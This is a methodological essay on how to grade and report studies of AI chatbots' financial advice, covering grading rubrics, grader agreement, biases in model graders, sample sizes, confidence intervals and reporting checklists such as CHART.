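*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) scored the same answers both by line and by whole return. The researchers gave models the data for 51 invented American tax returns and checked the most important lines. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of lines right but only 32% of whole returns. When the researchers allowed a difference of up to $5 on each line, 52% of returns passed. One return from another model failed because it gave the tax as $2,789 instead of $2,792. The model had applied the tax rates directly, but the official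 instructions require a lookup table. These models are now old, but the gap between 32% and 81% comes from the scoring rule and could appear with any model.

The case for all-pass grading is that people act on the whole answer, and with partial credit a high average can hide a disastrous mistake. If an answer explains seven aspects of a pension transfer perfectly but omits the deadline for accepting a guaranteed income, the saver may lose thousands of pounds. Bock and colleagues make a similar argument about tax returns, which the authorities expect to be entirely correct.

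One objection to all-pass grading is that it fails an answer with one missing caveat just as completely as an answer that invents a tax rule. It also makes a chatbot that misses one point in every answer look as bad as one that misses all eight. And it gives the rubric's author a great deal of power, since adding a few desirable but inessential points will turn many passes into failures.

The best solution is to combine pass-fail grading with partial credit. Before the test, experts name the few points an answer must include to be safe, and an answer that misses any of them fails. The remaining points earn partial credit. Akyürek and colleagues already had their experts sort points by severity, from "critically important" to "slightly important", so the extra work is small. If the study also publishes the mark for every point, readers who prefer another rule can apply it themselves.

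### Human graders and how well they agree

Graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, because someone who likes ChatGPT, or competes with it, may mark its answers unfairly. Hiding the name helps, but style can still reveal the model. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of work tasks from 44 occupations, experts compared unlabelled pieces of work. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person, and that Grok sometimes named itself. A study can standardise the formatting, ask graders to guess which model wrote each answer, and report how often they are right.

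At least two qualified people should grade each answer without seeing each other's marks. With one grader, nobody can tell a chatbot's mistake from the grader's own opinion. The usual measure of inter-rater agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each passed as many answers as they actually did but chose them at random. Suppose two graders agree on 80 of 100 answers, and each passes half of them. By chance, both would pass an answer 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and both would fail it 25% of the time, so pₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

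Now suppose that the graders again agree on 80 answers, but each passes 90. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.11. Each grader failed ten answers, but they never failed the same one, so they don't agree on what a bad answer looks like. A study could report 80% agreement for either pair of graders. But kappa can also be low when nearly every answer passes, even if the graders rarely disagree, so a study should report raw agreement, kappa and each grader's pass rate.

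Researchers also need to decide in advance what happens when graders disagree. A third expert can adjudicate, or the majority can rule. Wu and colleagues used three physicians per action and called an error severe only if all three rated it severe; otherwise they moved it down one level. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) plans to have its reviewers settle their differences over the rubric in writing before it is frozen. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, different physicians wrote the criteria, checked the evidence and ruled on disputes, and anyone with a direct conflict of interest over a criterion took no part in the final ruling on it. Whatever the procedure, researchers should calculate the published kappa from the marks given before adjudication, because resolving the disagreements first would inflate it.

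### Money's letter grades

Money (2025), an American personal finance site, ran a test with several graders but few of the other safeguards. In June 2025 it asked ChatGPT's o3 model and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 25 questions about retirement, housing, credit, investing and current events. Five staff members graded each answer from A to F, for a total of 250 grades. Gemini averaged 3.18 out of 4, which Money rounded to a B+, and ChatGPT averaged 2.82, a B−. The lowest grade anyone gave was a C.

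Money used one general rubric for all 25 questions. An A answer was thorough and accurate, a C answer had minor errors, and a D answer had significant errors. Graders had to decide for themselves what was significant, and some of their grades for the same answer were two full letters apart. ChatGPT advised people with student debt to apply to a scheme called Fresh Start by September 2025, though it had closed in autumn 2024. No grader gave that answer less than a C. That answer would have failed under a rubric that listed "names only schemes that are still open" as an essential point.

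Money acknowledges that the grades are subjective, and using five graders helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. But it didn't publish a measure of how much the graders agreed, and it doesn't mention hiding the models' names from them. Gemini's answers also tended to be longer, so it is hard to tell whether the graders were rewarding quality or length. The test is decent evidence that five financial journalists mostly liked the answers, but its grades can't be converted into an error rate.

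### Questions on which competent advisers differ

One of Money's editors marked down ChatGPT's suggestion that people buy cryptocurrency in regular instalments. The editor supports that approach for shares but considers crypto too speculative for it. Other experts might disagree.

Some disagreement comes from the question itself. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context. Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing facts to a question should therefore help, but perhaps not much, because ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly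 bad answers and split over borderline ones, so even well-trained graders with a good rubric will disagree about some answers.

Where competent advisers disagree about a recommendation, the rubric shouldn't require either view. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study rated each action from 1 to 9, and actions rated from 4 to 6 counted as neither errors nor omissions. A financial study could treat "sell the shares" and "buy more" the same way. It could still require answers to include points that advisers on both sides would expect, such as the tax on a sale and the danger of holding too much in one company. Researchers can identify these points by asking several advisers to rate each proposed point independently and keeping only those on which they agree. They should also report how many questions had contested recommendations, because a study that drops all such questions tests chatbots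 only on the easier part of an adviser's job.

### Grading with another model

Expert grading is slow. Each comparison in *GDPval* took more than an hour on average, and *HealthBench* has 48,562 different criteria. Most large studies therefore use a model grader, which receives the question, the answer and the rubric and grades each point. This can work well, but model graders have their own biases.

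The most familiar bias is a preference for longer answers. Early studies found that model graders had this preference regardless of quality, but later results are mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model graders and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length, though they used only one rubric, which asked the grader to choose the better of two answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its graders still preferred longer answers, while one, Claude Sonnet 4, preferred shorter ones. Length may therefore matter less than it did, but each study has to check its own grader. A rubric can also favour long answers even if the grader is unbiased, because an answer that mentions everything will meet more of the rubric's points. Deducting points for irrelevant material reduces this advantage.

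An answer's style can also affect its grade. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident answers, even wrong ones, among the known biases of model graders. Style can mislead people too. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* cites a study in which users often put more trust in an "extroverted" AI adviser even though its advice was worse. Tone has less room to influence graders when they check specific facts than when they give an overall mark.

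Model graders also tend to favour answers from their own developer's models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this in GPT and Claude graders even after allowing for answer length. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) showed that a strict rubric doesn't remove the bias. It used criteria that a computer program could check, such as whether a text contains commas, so the correct verdict was known. When an answer failed one of these criteria, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it. On HealthBench the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, although several graders there marked their own answers more harshly than others. Taking a majority vote among models from five developers reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

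Models on a grading panel may also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If all the models on a panel learned the same outdated tax threshold, they could all pass an answer that repeats it. The rubric should therefore state the correct threshold, so that the grader only has to compare the answer with it.

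People should write that rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that graders were about 27% more accurate with criteria from experts than with criteria from a model, and that a model that graded with its own rubric inflated the scores. Some financial research relies on models throughout. For *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, language models wrote the reference answers to 500 personal finance questions, and a jury of models ranked the replies to another 504. Such a test can show that one model's answers resemble another's, or that models rank them highly, but not that the advice is right.

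To validate a model grader, researchers have experts grade a random sample of the answers it graded. They then compare how closely the model agrees with the experts to how closely the experts agree with one another.

| Study | Measure | Experts with one another | Model grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, finance and law | Kappa | 0.589 | 0.603 |
| Wu and colleagues, medicine | Weighted kappa | 0.784 | 0.804 |
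| Gringras, medicine | Weighted kappa | 0.578 | 0.571 and 0.745 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas, on HealthBench | Raw agreement | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, 44 occupations | Raw agreement | 71% | 66% |

Weighted kappa gives some credit for near misses on a scale, so those values aren't comparable with the plain kappa in the first row. Within each row, the model grader agreed with experts about as well, or nearly as well, as the experts agreed with each other. *PRBench* is the closest to financial advice, and its result is encouraging. But that result is based on 101 tasks, and one of the three model graders it tested did worse, at 0.535.

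A model grader can agree well with experts and still give a study the wrong error rate. Suppose 70% of answers are good, and a strict grader wrongly fails a fifth of the good ones and wrongly passes a twentieth of the bad ones. It agrees with the experts on 84.5% of answers, with a kappa of 0.67, which is higher than the experts' agreement with each other in *PRBench*. Yet it passes only 57.5% of the answers, so the study would report an error rate of 42.5% instead of the true 30%. Such strictness is realistic, since Wu and colleagues noticed that their model grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. A study should therefore report how often its grader makes each kind of mistake, separately for each developer's models, and correct the overall error rate if the two kinds don't cancel out.

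A grader that gives consistent verdicts still needs this check. One grader that Norman and colleagues tested gave almost identical verdicts each time it saw the same pair of answers, but it strongly favoured answers in one position. Norman and colleagues recommend repeating each grading at least three times, swapping the order of the answers, and reporting kappa alongside raw agreement. They equate 85% raw agreement on one test with a kappa of about 0.48, and attribute the gap to chance. But with three equally common verdicts, chance agreement would be a third and kappa would be about 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people had called ties, and if their kappa includes them, that could explain much of the gap.

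### Grading human advisers too

A chatbot's error rate means little without the error rate of human advisers graded the same way. An adviser who mentions each of eight required points 90% of the time will fail 57% of the time if a pass requires all eight. A reader who sees only the chatbot's result will probably assume that a professional would have passed.

A fair comparison would give advisers and chatbots the same questions, mix their answers together, and have graders who don't know the source mark them all on the same rubric. Wu and colleagues did something close to this in medicine. They had 101 physicians write plans for the same cases as the AI systems and scored them on the same rubric. Even the physicians who had AI help scored lower than many AI systems did alone. The researchers also calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6%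 for the models. A severe error rate of 24.6% is less alarming with that baseline, and a financial study could include the same comparison by scoring what savers would do without any advice.

Blind grading of human advisers is difficult because the length of an answer can reveal who wrote it. In *WHBench* (2026), medical experts wrote 94 words on average, while models typically wrote 200 to 500, so a grader could often guess which was which. Short answers also meet fewer points on a long rubric, though an adviser who writes three sentences may know about a contribution limit and be leaving it for the next meeting. Researchers can reduce both problems by giving people and models the same instructions about length and completeness, and by letting advisers use their normal reference materials.

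Ideally the study would also recruit its advisers at random from a professional register. A firm's best planners would set a higher standard than the advice most people can get, and advisers who helped write the rubric would have an unfair advantage. Much of the job is asking questions, so a written test will still understate what a good adviser does unless both the advisers and the chatbots can ask them.

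## How much can a small set of questions show?

In March 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok added $200 of utilities to $3,700 of rent and got $4,900. That one answer proves that Grok could fail at simple addition, but it doesn't show how often Grok failed, since the next thousand sums might all have been right. Studies of AI financial advice make both kinds of claim, but only a claim about how often an error happens needs a sample.

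Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same distinction for safety tests. A failure that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that a model is capable of it, and a run of good results can't settle whether a model is capable of failing. But a single failure can even be reassuring about how often the model fails. By Kaur's figures, exactly one failure in 520 tries is about seven times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%.

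A handful of examples is most useful for discovering kinds of failure. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes a case from the paper *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor: A Re-Examination*. A client had spent his savings on cancer treatment and was taking money out of his 401(k), an American workplace pension. ChatGPT replied compassionately, but it told him that such withdrawals should be a last resort and offered no other practical solution. A rubric writer could learn from this case to mark sympathy and practical help separately. The case also illustrates the harm better than a percentage would. One case can't show how many people in trouble would get a reply like that, whether another chatbot would do better, or whether ChatGPT is improving.

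### The Walter Bradley Center test

Isaac Warshaw, Valentina Liberman and Gary Smith put 12 financial questions to four models between 25 and 27 March 2025 for the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, an American organisation. They published the results in Mind Matters as *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice*. An answer got 1 point if both the financial analysis and the arithmetic were right, 0.5 if only the analysis was right, and 0 if the analysis was wrong.

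| Model | Points out of 12 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2 | 1.5 |

The most common complaint was that the models did not account for the time value of money, the principle that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year. One question asked whether to buy a $999.99 television through a plan that cost $175.50 a month for 12 months. The equivalent annual interest rate is 166% if the first payment is due a month after purchase and 213% if it is due on the day of purchase. DeepSeek divided the extra cost by the price and got 110.6%, which ignores that the buyer pays down the debt during the year. Grok gave 187%, a figure it took from similar plans. ChatGPT's answer was that the rate was very high, "likely over 100%", and Gemini's was only that the plan cost much more than the television.

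Other answers left out the most important fact. When asked which type of retirement account a wealthy businessman should use, none of the models compared his tax rate when he pays money in with his tax rate when he takes it out. When asked for the first-year return on buying a home to live in, all four counted the costs but not the rent saved, and so reported losses of 6.68% to 16.33%. DeepSeek treated an annuity that starts at age 80 as if it would pay out for ever.

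The only question that all four models answered correctly was about how a parent could pay college costs without running into the limit on tax-free gifts. Gemini's 1.5 points must therefore be one point for that answer, half a point for another and nothing for the remaining ten.

The press drew broad conclusions. Al-Sibai's *Top Chatbots Are Giving Horrible Financial Advice* reported the scores and the number of questions correctly, but its headline was about chatbots in general. VICE wrote that "the results were clear" and that the chatbots "seem to have gotten everything wrong", although ChatGPT earned 5 of 12 points. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the test is now mainly useful as an example of what 12 questions can and can't establish.

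### The range around a score

Suppose ChatGPT's 5 points were five right answers and seven wrong ones, and the team had drawn its questions at random from a much larger collection. ChatGPT might have answered 3 or 7 correctly on another 12 questions from that collection. A 95% confidence interval is a range that accounts for this variation. If the team repeated the test many times with new questions and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain ChatGPT's true rate of right answers.

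The textbook formula takes the observed rate p and the number of questions n, and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 5 out of 12 it gives 14% to 70%. This formula works badly for small samples, and if a chatbot gets every question right it gives an interval of zero width, as though the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated tests where they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which behaves much better:

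(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval was among the best for small sets of right-or-wrong answers. For 5 right answers out of 12, the interval is (0.417 + 0.160 ± 0.322)/1.320, or about 19% to 68%. ChatGPT-4o might therefore get as few as one in five questions of this kind right, or as many as two in three.

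If some of ChatGPT's points came from half marks, the true interval would probably be a little narrower, because the right-or-wrong formula tends to overstate the uncertainty when answers can earn fractions of a point (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). The assumption of random sampling matters more. The interval from 19% to 68% allows only for chance. The team called its questions "straightforward" but didn't explain how it chose them, and no formula can relate a hand-picked list to the questions people ask in general.

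Adding questions reduces the margin of error slowly, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For a chatbot that is right about half the time, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 questions, 5 with 400, and 3 with 1,000.

### Comparing two chatbots

ChatGPT scored more than three times as much as Gemini on the same 12 questions. Because both models answered the same questions, the right way to compare them is question by question. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to decide which is better.

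Gemini's one fully correct answer was to the college question, which ChatGPT also got right. If ChatGPT's 5 points were five fully correct answers, then ChatGPT alone was fully right on four questions and Gemini alone on none. If the two models were equally good, each of those four differences would be like a coin toss. The chance that all four favour ChatGPT would be (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, and the chance that all four favour the same model would be 1 in 8. This exact paired test therefore gives p = 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. It would have taken six differences, all favouring the same model, to get below the threshold (p = 0.031). Counting the half marks could change the result, but it would still rest on 12 questions.

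None of this shows that the models were equally good. ChatGPT-4o may well have been better, and the test was too small to tell.

Comparing only the best and worst of several models makes it even easier to mistake luck for skill. The four models earned an average of 28% of the available points. If each had the same 28% chance of answering any question correctly, the best and worst would still finish about three questions apart on average, compared with the actual gap of 3.5 points.

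Other small tests produced the opposite order. Money graded Gemini above ChatGPT three months later, and in 2026 Which? put Gemini first and ChatGPT joint last. The three results don't strictly contradict one another, because the model versions, questions and grading all differed. But a reader who saw only one of them would have formed a firm and possibly mistaken idea of which chatbot to use.

Ranking chatbots takes far more questions than any of these tests had. Miller works through an example in which two models do badly on broadly the same questions and their answers don't vary by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, researchers would need about 970 questions. On the same assumptions, a gap of 10 points would take fewer than 90. Pairing, which means comparing the models on the same questions, helps in both cases because an unusually hard set lowers both scores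 and so has less effect on the difference between them.

Trends are even harder to measure, because the questions usually change along with the models. A year earlier, Smith (2024) had tested three models on 11 prompts in *LLMs Can't Be Trusted for Financial Advice* and found them "riddled with arithmetic and critical-thinking mistakes". Al-Sibai called the 2025 finding almost identical. But according to her article, the earlier models were ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard. Since the two tests used different models and different numbers of prompts, their similar verdicts don't establish whether chatbots had improved. If each test used new questions, researchers would need about 80 per test to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of accuracy from 20% to 40%.

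### When a test finds no errors

Small tests can also make chatbots look too good. Suppose a chatbot answers 30 questions about pensions without a mistake. If its true error rate were 10%, it would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of doing so. If the rate were 5%, the chance would be about 21%. So the perfect score makes error rates much above 10% implausible, but it is quite compatible with a rate of 5%.

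The rule of three gives a quick upper limit for results like this. If a chatbot answers n independent questions with no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − error rate)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 30 questions the limit is 10%, and a chatbot would have to answer 299 questions without an error to lower it to 1%.

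An error rate of 1% could still matter. If each of the nearly eight million UK adults who use AI for personal finance asked one question, about 80,000 of them would get a wrong answer. A random sample of questions is very unlikely to reveal rare but ruinous mistakes, such as advice to transfer a pension to a fraudster. Researchers do better to write questions meant to provoke these mistakes and to report the results as evidence of what can happen.

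### Why repeats are not new questions

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so many researchers ask each question more than once, which makes the number of answers look impressive. Saturn's test had 121 questions and an average pass rate of 43%. The company asked each question five times, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026), for a total of 605 answers per model. If those answers were independent, the margin of error for a model with a pass rate near 43% would be about 4 points.

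They aren't independent. A chatbot that doesn't know about the limit on pension contributions will probably leave it out all five times, and the fifth omission adds little to what the first one showed. Statisticians measure this with the within-question correlation, ρ. It is 1 if a chatbot always gets the same verdict on a given question, and 0 if two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions. With m answers per question, the design effect is

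1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.8, the design effect for five answers is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The 605 answers carry as much information as about 144 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 8 points.

| Within-question correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error at a 43% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
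| 0 | 1 | 605 | 3.9 points |
| 0.5 | 3 | 202 | 6.8 points |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 144 | 8.1 points |
| 1 | 5 | 121 | 8.8 points |

If each question were asked only once, the margin of error would be 8.8 points. At a correlation of 0.8 between answers to the same question, the other 484 answers reduce that margin by less than one point. Repeating the questions indefinitely would reduce it only to 7.9 points, because answers to one question can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent answers, where ρ is the correlation (1.25 answers in this case). A margin of 4 points would require about 600 different questions.

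The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, but a realistic one. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each, which is close to the 121-by-five design. The median correlation was 0.744. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems. Treating every run as independent made the margins of error about half the correct width. With correct margins, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate. Financial answers may vary more than code, especially as these models ran on a setting that makes their output less random than usual. Researchers should therefore calculate the correlation from their own data.

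Repeating questions improves precision more when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In another of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions, and chance affects their answers so much that the within-question correlation is only a third. Asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest gap between the models that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By contrast, *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, asked 225 questions 30 times each, with a setting that made the answers to each question almost identical. Counting all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the margin of error about 5.5 times too small.

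Questions that resemble one another cause the same problem. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, had about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Its thousands of questions provided only as much information as about 130 unrelated ones, so the margin of error was 7.5 points instead of 1.2. A financial test could easily make this mistake by asking about one pension allowance ten times with different names and salaries.

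Grading an answer repeatedly with the same model also adds little information, because a model that misreads a rubric will usually misread it again. On one test in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Miller recommends the simplest remedy for repeated answers, which is to average the answers to each question and then calculate the margin from those averages, so that 121 questions count as 121 observations. Related questions need a similar correction for their group. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction still gave intervals that were too narrow for small samples, while a Bayesian model of the groups did well.

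### What repeats do measure

A study has to ask each question more than once to show how consistent a chatbot is. Imagine two chatbots with a pass rate of 43%. The first always passes the same 43% of questions and always fails the rest. The second has a 43% chance of passing any question each time someone asks it. A user of the second could notice a problem by asking again and getting a different answer, whereas the first would repeat its mistake and seem reliable.

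NIST found a milder version of this contrast in two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On problems about whether an argument was valid, performance varied less between questions, but the models more often changed their answer when asked the same question again. The average score doesn't show this difference. A study of financial advice could show it by reporting how many questions a chatbot passed every time, sometimes and never.

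Repeats also give a precise score for the exact questions in a test. If Saturn's claim were only about its own 121 questions, the margin of error would be less than 2 points with a correlation of 0.8, because chance in choosing the questions would not matter. For a claim about all questions of that kind, the margin would be 8 points. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each question two or three times to estimate how much the answers vary, then using the rest of the budget for new questions.

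### What a larger sample can't repair

A bigger sample reduces the effect of chance but not any bias in the questions or the grading. For example, the strict model grader turns a true error rate of 30% into a reported 42.5%. In a test of 40 questions it might fail 17 answers, and the Wilson interval would run from 29% to 58%, which includes the true rate. With 10,000 questions the interval would be much narrower, from 41.5% to 43.5%, but it would exclude the true rate.

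The Bradley Center test may have graded some answers too leniently and others too harshly. Its graders passed all four answers to the college question, which asked about books, board, room and tuition. The American exemption for paying a college directly covers only tuition, so an answer that recommended paying the whole bill directly was partly wrong. The graders also marked ChatGPT's answer about the television as flawed because it didn't calculate the interest rate properly, though its statement that the rate was probably above 100% would have given a buyer fair warning. Several of the questions also involved the time value of money. With 1,200 more like them, the team could have estimated very precisely how well chatbots handled that kind of problem, but not how often they gave bad answers to the questions people usually ask about money.

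## What must a study publish so that others can check it?

A second team can grade a chatbot study's original answers again to check whether the marks were fair. It can also put the same questions to the same model again to see whether the chatbot gives similar answers another day, or ask new questions to see whether the result holds beyond the original list. If a study graded its answers fairly but asked only trick questions, the first two checks would probably confirm its result, but a new set of ordinary questions probably would not.

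A second team can re-grade a study's answers from documents alone, even long after the developer has withdrawn the model. To re-run the study, the team needs the full configuration, and the model must still be available. To write comparable new questions, the team needs to know the sampling frame and how the first team sampled from it.

### The publication list

| What to publish | Why the result depends on it |
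|---|---|
| Every question word for word, with any follow-ups | A change of wording can change the advice |
| The date of each query | Developers update models, and governments change the rules |
| Model version, free or paid tier, reasoning setting, web access | A different setting can produce a different answer |
| App or developer interface, with all instructions | The app adds instructions and tools of its own |
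| Location and memory settings | The chatbot may assume a country or use facts from earlier chats |
| Number of runs, and which answers counted | Someone who asks five times could report only the worst reply |
| Every raw answer | Nobody can re-grade a summary |
| Rubric, answer key and instructions to graders | They determine what counts as an error |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Dropping answers changes the error rate |
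| Analysis code | It records how marks became a headline figure |

Exclusions are easy to overlook. Suppose a chatbot answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines to answer 10. Its error rate is 30% if the researchers include the refusals but don't count them as errors, 33% if they exclude them, and 40% if they count them as errors. All three are defensible, but a reader who sees only one can't work out the others.

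A chatbot's name doesn't identify the model behind it. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a test of advice about vitamin D, warns that the same name may refer to different models over time. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025) recommends a dated identifier such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", because OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times after releasing it.

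Researchers can reach many models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts directly to the model. This makes it easy to ask hundreds of questions, and researchers can often keep the model version fixed. But most savers use the app, where the developer's standing instructions, web search and memory can all affect the answer. A study that makes claims about the advice the public gets therefore needs to collect answers from the app. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a test of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, used five chatbots' official websites and evaluated each product in its recorded configuration.

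Memory matters because a chatbot may bring personal details from old chats into a new one. Quartz (2026) describes a test of seven AI tools in which some gave different financial guidance depending on the race or gender of the person in the prompt. Such details stored in a researcher's account could affect the answers without appearing in any published prompt. The simplest precaution is to use a new account with memory switched off, though many users leave it on.

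### CHART, a checklist from medicine

Medical researchers already have a similar list. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) sets out the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), which has 12 items and 39 subitems. The group started from a review of 137 studies of chatbots' health advice. Fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts, and according to *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, only one fully described the version of its model. An advisory committee of 531 people, including doctors, AI researchers and journal editors, then rated possible items in two rounds, and a panel of 48 agreed on the final list.

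CHART covers most of the items in the table above. Studies that follow it should also report their funding, the authors' conflicts of interest, how they set the sample size, whether graders knew which chatbot they were marking, and whether any answers were harmful. CHART covers whether each prompt went into a separate chat, but it has no item for memory.

A study can complete a reporting checklist and still be unsound. The CHART Collaborative calls CHART a reporting guideline, not a tool for judging quality. Its explanatory paper illustrates the items with extracts from an imaginary study. Its researchers report that they knew which chatbot they were grading and didn't check whether its answers were repeatable. They also report that two surgeons thought one wrong answer could have caused considerable harm, but under the next item they say they detected no harmful answers. These extracts would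 satisfy the checklist, but a reader could see the problems.

*Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* followed CHART where its records allowed. It reports that the researchers ran the test from China on 1 July 2026, that they picked 15 Google search terms rather than sampling them at random, and that the statistics apply only to those 15. These details let readers see how little they can conclude from the result about other questions.

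CHART covers health, but a financial study could use nearly all of it unchanged. The study would mainly need to add the tax year and jurisdiction for every answer in the key, the user's assumed circumstances, and the settings for memory and web search.

### Preregistration

CHART also asks for a study protocol, or research plan. Researchers preregister a study by putting a dated copy of this plan in a public registry before they collect any answers. For a test of financial advice, the plan would fix the questions, configuration, number of runs, rubric, pass rule, exclusions and analysis.

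Registering a study's method in advance is meant to keep researchers from choosing it by its result, even unconsciously. With three ways to count refusals, two pass rules, and a choice of whether to include trick questions, the same answers could produce 12 different error rates. If the team registered in advance which one would be its headline figure, readers know that it didn't pick the most striking one afterward.

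Researchers can still change their plans if they disclose the changes. The CHART Collaborative published its protocol in advance and later listed its departures from it, such as holding three panel meetings instead of two. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* reports that the researchers didn't register a protocol but defined their criteria and statistics before scoring any answers. Defining methods early is good practice even without registration, but readers then can't check that it was done.

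Preregistration offers weaker protection in chatbot research than in drug trials. Researchers can't quickly run a drug trial in secret, but they can put 50 questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, look at the answers and then register a plan. Registering the plan before the model's release would prevent this, and developers release new models often enough to make that practical.

### The University of Illinois studies

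Researchers at the University of Illinois have tested successive versions of ChatGPT on the same questions. Schlosky, Karadas and Raskie (2024), in *ChatGPT, Help! I Am in Financial Trouble*, wrote 21 cases about invented people, such as a man with $500,000 of gambling debts who wins $750,000 in a lottery. They gave the cases to the free version of ChatGPT-3.5 and printed its answers in full, followed by their assessments. They judged the advice a suitable starting point, but found it was generic, lacked clear priorities, often ignored tax and contained errors in both retirement calculations.

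Schlosky and Raskie (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor*, put 21 cases to ChatGPT-4o in two ways. They first entered each case alone, then added an introduction telling ChatGPT that it was a very competent financial adviser with a robust understanding of tax law. They also tried seven of the cases on ChatGPT-5. Schlosky, who teaches finance, and Raskie, a certified financial planner, assessed the answers together and gave no numerical scores.

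| Case | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4o, case alone | ChatGPT-4o, with introduction | ChatGPT-5, without and with introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery win | Ignored tax | Ignored tax | Considered tax | Not tested |
| Saving for college | Didn't mention 529 plans, a tax-favoured account | Suggested them | Suggested them | Not tested |
| $500,000 in cash found in a wall | Ignored legal issues | Assumed the finders owned it | Assumed the finders owned it | Told them to check their legal claim |
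| Yearly retirement income that leaves a $500,000 inheritance (correct answer $400,245) | Wrong | $171,727 | $380,267 | $400,265 and $400,246 |

ChatGPT-5 improved most in its calculations, coming within $21 of the right answer on the harder retirement problem. Schlosky and Raskie saw little change in the quality of its advice. It suggested that the couple who found $500,000 in cash set aside 35–40% of it for tax, but it also praised them for having put $450,000 of it into index funds. In another case, neither ChatGPT-4o nor ChatGPT-5 discussed the tax on a $5 million trading profit.

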